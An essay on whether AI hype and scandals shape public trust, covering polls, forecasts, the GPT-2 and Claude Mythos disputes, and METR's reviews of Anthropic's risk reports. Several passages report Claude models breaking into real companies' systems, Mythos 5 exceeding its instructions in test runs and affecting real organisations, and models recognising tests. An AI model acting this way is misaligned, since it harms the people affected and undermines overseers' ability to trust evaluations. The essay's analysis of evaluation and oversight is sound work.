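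Pew has also asked almost directly whether AI is hype. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 adults to think about everything they had heard or read about AI. Only 21% said it had been made a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% said it had been made a smaller deal and 36% said people had described it about right. Yam told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she found this notable because she herself felt a little saturated by AI headlines.

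Pew conducted the survey from June 9 to 15, 2025, two months after prosecutors charged Nate's founder and just after Builder.ai's collapse, while people were sharing the false story about its 700 engineers. The survey was therefore well timed to detect whether exposures easily persuade people that AI is hype. However, Pew had no comparable result from before the scandals, so the share might have been even lower than 21% a few months earlier. The wording is also broad enough that "a smaller deal than it really is" could describe the view of someone who thinks AI's dangers get too little attention.

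*96% of Americans says they've tried AI; 51% say it's overhyped* (Sellers, 2026) reports a much higher figure. The article is paywalled, and its headline doesn't include who conducted the survey or how the question was phrased. "Overhyped" is also a weaker criticism than "mostly hype", since someone could apply it to a technology they use every day. Pew's result deserves more weight until the wording is clear.

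### How public forecasts compare with expert ones

Forecasts measure belief in capability better than most poll questions, because respondents have to give a date or a number. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), 2030 among AI experts, and 2037 among the public.

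The public therefore still expected progress, but at a slower pace. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 a model could do tasks of up to three hours with 80% success, compared with 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed. METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If the 80% figure were still about a quarter of that, as in METR's original study, the best models would now manage nearly seven hours, close to what the public had expected for 2037.

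Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed the public alongside economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030. The public seems to underestimate the speed of progress, but typical members of the public aren't broadly skeptical of frontier AI capabilities.

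### Whether scandals caused the distrust

If AI scandals had greatly changed public opinion, it should have shifted as they accumulated. Some measures hardly moved, and others became more negative.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% in 2023 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew) | 59% in 2024 | 59% in February 2026 |
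| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Public's expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale (Forecasting Research Institute) | 7.18 in summer 2025 | 7.25 in spring 2026 |

Pew's measure of concern changed most between 2022 and 2023, when it rose from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so people were discovering what chatbots could do. Pew's most recent survey (Pew Research Center, 2026) found concern back at 52%, after three years that included the charges over Nate, AllHere and iLearningEngines and the collapse of Builder.ai. Quinnipiac's measure of trust in information from AI also changed little between April 2025 and March 2026.

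Fear for jobs explains the worsening of Gallup's figures in a year of scandals at least as well as the scandals do. Among adults under 30, the share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, the sharpest drop in any age group. There is no obvious reason why the Builder.ai scandal would have upset younger adults more than older ones.

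Party politics also matters. Between 2024 and 2026, lack of confidence in AI companies rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. These changes cancelled out in the national figure. A scandal that everyone heard about is unlikely to have moved the two parties in opposite directions.

People's own experience with AI could hide an effect of the scandals. About half of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from a third in 2024, though Pew changed its question slightly between the two surveys. In YouGov's July poll, heavy users rated AI's abilities more highly. In another YouGov survey, 82% of avid users trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 69% of all users. Part of that difference must come from distrustful people choosing not to use AI. But if using AI also persuades people that it works, growing use could have offset any disbelief the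 scandals caused and kept the overall poll results flat.

Ordinary polls would also miss a small effect. In the earlier example using Bayes' rule, one start-up fraud lowered a reader's belief from 80% to 79%. If public opinion moved by one point, a pollster would need to survey about 19,000 people each time, before and after, to distinguish the change from chance. Steady polls are therefore evidence against scandals having turned many people into disbelievers, but they can't show that scandals had no effect.

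None of these experiments and polls isolates the effect of scandals from job fears, personal use and distrust of large firms. An experiment could do it by giving people one of three articles at random:

- a true story about an AI company that secretly used human workers
- a true story about a similar fraud at a company with no connection to AI
- a story about something unrelated

The researchers would then ask how much people trusted the exposed company, how much they trusted OpenAI or Google, and how likely they thought it was that a current model could do a particular task. Random assignment would spread anxious workers, heavy users and people who already disliked big companies evenly across the groups. The non-AI fraud would show how much of the distrust was about fraud in general. Asking again a month later would show whether any of the distrust lasted.

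In the press release announcing the charges against Nate's founder, the acting US attorney said that this kind of deception makes investors "skeptical of real breakthroughs" and diverts money from honest start-ups. He offered no data, and prosecutors bringing a fraud case have a reason to stress the harm that fraud does.

Research on other frauds makes it plausible that AI-washing scandals make the public more skeptical of AI. *Corporate Scandals and Household Stock Market Participation* (Giannetti and Wang, 2016) found that after corporate fraud was exposed in an American state, households there held fewer shares, including shares in honest companies. To test whether fraud was the cause, Giannetti and Wang used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which exposed more frauds in states where the firm had more clients. Share ownership fell further in those states. But people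 who sell shares because they no longer trust company accounts aren't necessarily skeptical of the companies' technology.

There is little sign of such a retreat from AI. A year after the charges against Nate's founder, investors rushed to buy shares in Allbirds when it announced its move into AI computing. One day's trading in one company doesn't represent all investors, and the professionals who fund start-ups may have become more careful. If they now insist on seeing the kind of automation data that Nate allegedly kept secret, they are acting on the narrow conclusion. A start-up with a real breakthrough could show them that data.

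## Warning about AI risk without relying on hype

People who warn that advanced AI could cause serious harm need to convince others that AI models are very capable, or soon will be. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the models, and polls show that most Americans have little confidence that those companies will act responsibly. People may therefore distrust a warning that repeats a company's claims. The warning can even sound like an advertisement, because saying that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous also suggests that it is worth buying.

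### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. It means criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology and objects only to the consequences. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term to Cory Doctorow's remarks about Meta's "mind-control ray". Meta wants investors to believe it's amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Facebook controls people's minds is repeating that sales pitch, even if they want to hurt the company.

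A Vice podcast applied the idea to AI, suggesting that people who predict ruin are often selling something. That is a good reason to ask who gains from a warning. But Vinsel's complaint is that critics worry about what a technology will do without first checking whether it works. The complaint doesn't apply to critics who have checked and found that the technology works.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

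The best-known early dispute began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, partly for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. VentureBeat reported that critics, including François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, called this fearmongering and a publicity stunt. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics who worked on language, many of whom thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

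Critics also objected that outsiders couldn't fully verify OpenAI's results without the model. According to The Next Web, researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by one with 774 million in August and the full version, with about 1.5 billion, in November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it said it couldn't be aware of every threat (Sophos, 2019). Several outsiders had also rebuilt all or part of the model, according to a history by CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University.

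The critics were mostly right about GPT-2 itself, since the feared misuse didn't visibly happen, although the delay may have prevented some of it. They were less right to dismiss the broader concern. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that the issues with large models would grow over time, and the same series of models led to ChatGPT three years later. CSET makes a reasonable case for caution even if GPT-2 wasn't especially risky, but most readers took a different message from the headlines, which was that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

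### The dispute over Claude Mythos

People had the same argument again on a larger scale in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to about 40 companies. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport quotes Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision not to release it a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving. In *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable 'Weapons We Can't Even Envision'*, Small (2026) quotes the researcher Roman Yampolskiy's warning of "novel weapons we can't even envision".

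In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the demonstration was a proof of concept, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. "I feel that we were played," he wrote. Two months later, Anthropic put a version of Mythos on sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that the company's valuation had risen sharply after the warning, and that anyone willing to pay could now use the supposedly too dangerous model.

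Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version, with safeguards that Mythos 5 didn't have in the same form. Selling a restricted model doesn't contradict a warning about an unrestricted one, but it does mean the safeguards need checking.

METR (2026) provided some outside evidence of the model's ability the same month, after running Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. The results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, which Marcus could fairly cite against talk of a sudden leap. But time horizons on that trend were doubling every few months, so an on-trend result was not reassuring.

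### Whether a warning is only marketing

Some warnings come from people and organizations with no model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body. Even Marcus thought the Mythos demonstration proved that society needed "to get our regulatory and technical house in order". Independent critics and non-profit groups may have other interests, such as book sales or donations, but those don't depend on sales of Claude subscriptions.

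Other disclosures are hard to explain as marketing because they make the company look bad. In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons had not covered its contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious disclosure in the company's risk report. The lapse suggests that Anthropic was careless and does nothing to make Claude look clever.

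The incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems are more ambiguous, since a skeptic could say that a successful break-in advertises the model's skill. But Anthropic kept looking for incidents after disclosing the first ones, which a company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of tests and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth. It then extended the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

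But Anthropic also played the incidents down. It told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter, which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled this better. Amodei also defended Anthropic more broadly, saying it had often put safety ahead of sales, for example by delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledged that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly and doesn't consider any of them a nefarious scheme, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

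A developer has an interest in exaggerating what its models can do and in understating how often they misbehave. Its statements deserve more weight when they go against that interest.

When a company has a motive to exaggerate, its claim is weaker evidence, because the company might have said the same thing even if it were false. The claim may still be true. Suppose a developer would withhold a dangerous model 80% of the time, and would withhold an impressive but not dangerous one for publicity 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who thought it 20% likely that the model was dangerous should move to about 33% after learning that the developer had withheld it. The announcement deserves some attention, but much less than Friedman gave it.

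Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, took a similar position on Mythos. A commentator had argued that the evidence for the model's abilities was overwhelming and that Anthropic had no incentive to lie, at least "not outside of the margins". Barnes replied that there was an "obvious commercial incentive" to play up a model's capabilities and the company's lead over competitors. Someone can accept that this incentive exists and still think Mythos is very capable.

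The accusation that AI warnings are marketing is strongest when a company announces an ability, withholds the model and releases too little information for anyone else to test the claim. The company then controls both the evidence and the timing. The accusation is also stronger when a safety measure protects the company's business. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic at first made its new model give worse help with machine-learning research without telling users. After an angry reaction, it changed the policy so that the model would refuse openly or pass the request to a weaker model. The restriction might slow dangerous AI development, but it would also slow Anthropic's competitors.

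### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can make such disputes easier to settle. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* covering its models up to July 15. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic argued, among other things, that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It conceded that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour during a test less reassuring.

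In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

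An advocate who quotes only "far from adequate" leaves out that METR thought the risk was low. Anthropic would mislead people just as badly by quoting only that METR agreed. METR's reason for agreeing matters most, because it was the model's limited capability, which offers less protection with every stronger model.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. It agreed that this risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),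 METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Some people doubt that METR is independent enough for its reviews to mean much. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works in a building that hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Anthropic could also veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and they had not changed any conclusions. They worked only from the risk report.

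These ties cast more doubt on METR's agreement than on its criticism. A reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic might have called the risk low, but would have had little reason to call the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. That addresses the shortage of information, but Anthropic still controls the access. Anthropic also kept the right to redact what METR published, and explained its heavy redactions in November as a way to avoid helping other AI developers.

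A developer's claim that a model is safe needs as much checking as a claim that it's dangerous. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. For example, an earlier post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, notes that Anthropic said its Claude Sonnet 4 model fell below its level of concern for biological weapons but didn't explain how it had decided that.

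### Writing a warning that others can check

Someone who wants to warn people about AI can avoid most of these problems by following five rules:

1. Concede the frauds. Companies have faked AI, and defending them wastes credibility.
2. Name the system and the date. "AI" can't be tested, but Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 can.
3. Separate what outsiders have verified from what the developer reports, and both from forecasts.
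4. State the limits, including the test conditions and what the model failed to do.
5. Make a prediction with a deadline and a probability, and say what would count against it.

The introduction to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, asserts that Anthropic has built an AI that "can break into almost any computer on Earth". The warning gives no test conditions and doesn't separate Anthropic's claims from anyone else's findings. It also goes further than the evidence. A flaw in an operating system doesn't give an attacker every computer that runs it, because the attacker still has to reach the machine and get past its other defences, and the owner may already have installed a fix.

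A version that follows the rules is longer and less exciting:

Some companies have faked AI, and Anthropic profits when people think its models are powerful, so its word alone shouldn't settle how capable they are. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off the public version's safeguards, and it says no harm resulted. Anthropic reported in April that an earlier version had found thousands of serious software flaws. Neither report shows that the model can break into any given computer. We think there is a 70% chance that, by the end of 2027, a national cybersecurity agency will report that an AI agent broke into a hospital, bank or power company through a previously unknown flaw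 without a person directing each step. If no agency has, that will count against our view of how fast this danger is growing.

The test-run figures come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which describes the institute's findings. The 70% is only an illustration, and an author should use a number they believe.

Readers can score such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time averages 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Readers can learn little about a forecaster from one forecast, but a public list of twenty would show them whether the forecaster's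 warnings deserve attention.

### Common mistakes

One frequent mistake is to cite a demonstration as evidence of a trend. Nine runs out of 43 show how one model behaved in one test, not that models are becoming more aggressive. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less when it reran the scenario. Those models also said more often that they were being tested, so it's unclear how much their behaviour had improved. Claiming a trend requires comparable measurements of many models over time, as METR has for time horizons.

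People also treat evidence of one ability as evidence of another. Anthropic's announcement was mainly about finding flaws in software, but Yampolskiy's warning extended to biological and chemical weapons, and Friedman's to superintelligence. Those dangers may be real, but each needs its own evidence.

Skeptics can know the technology well, though some advocates treat them all as ignorant of it. When Chollet criticised the GPT-2 decision, he had already built software that many AI researchers used, and Jurkovic and colleagues study frontier models for a living. A skeptic may accept everything a model can do and still doubt that the developer has shown it to be dangerous. Citing a machine-checked proof doesn't address that doubt, because the proof only shows what the model can do.

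### The costs of being wrong

A person who hears a warning can err by dismissing a real danger or by spending money and effort on a false one. Which error is worse depends on what heeding the warning would require.

Suppose a hospital could spend $200,000 a year to fix software flaws faster. If the warnings about AI hacking are right, it has a 20% chance each year of an attack that would cost $10 million, and the faster repairs would halve that chance, saving an expected $1 million a year. If the warnings are wrong, assume for simplicity that the repairs save nothing. The hospital should pay for them if it thinks the warnings are more than 20% likely to be right, because 20% of $1 million is $200,000. So it can have good reason to act even if it thinks the warnings are probably hype. But if the repairs cost $2 million a year, they wouldn't be worth it even if the warnings were certainly right.

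People who fear that AI could escape human control apply similar reasoning to a much larger loss. Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk is urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. A slowdown would delay useful products and medical research, but on this view, waiting for conclusive evidence is also risky. Society could speed up again if the fear proved mistaken, but it might not be able to recover from losing control of AI.

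Skeptics reply that this reasoning can justify almost anything, because anyone can imagine a loss so large that drastic action seems necessary even if the loss is very unlikely. Drastic action can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that extreme measures to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies or governments. They prefer policies that help society withstand many kinds of AI failure. Doctorow and Vinsel worry more that public debate about imaginary powers can draw attention away from the harm a company is already doing.

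False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. When Marcus dismissed the fuss over Mythos, he recalled rumours in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 model was too dangerous to release, and called this "a common trick to grab headlines". Losing credibility does the most harm to advocates who expect the danger to grow, because they will need people to listen later.

The two sides disagree less about modest measures than about drastic ones. Marcus thinks the Mythos announcement was overblown but wants better regulation and security, and Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence about risk. Neither proposal depends on believing that catastrophe is likely. A long halt to AI development would be far more disruptive, so anyone who asks for one needs much stronger evidence that the danger is real and that a halt would reduce it.
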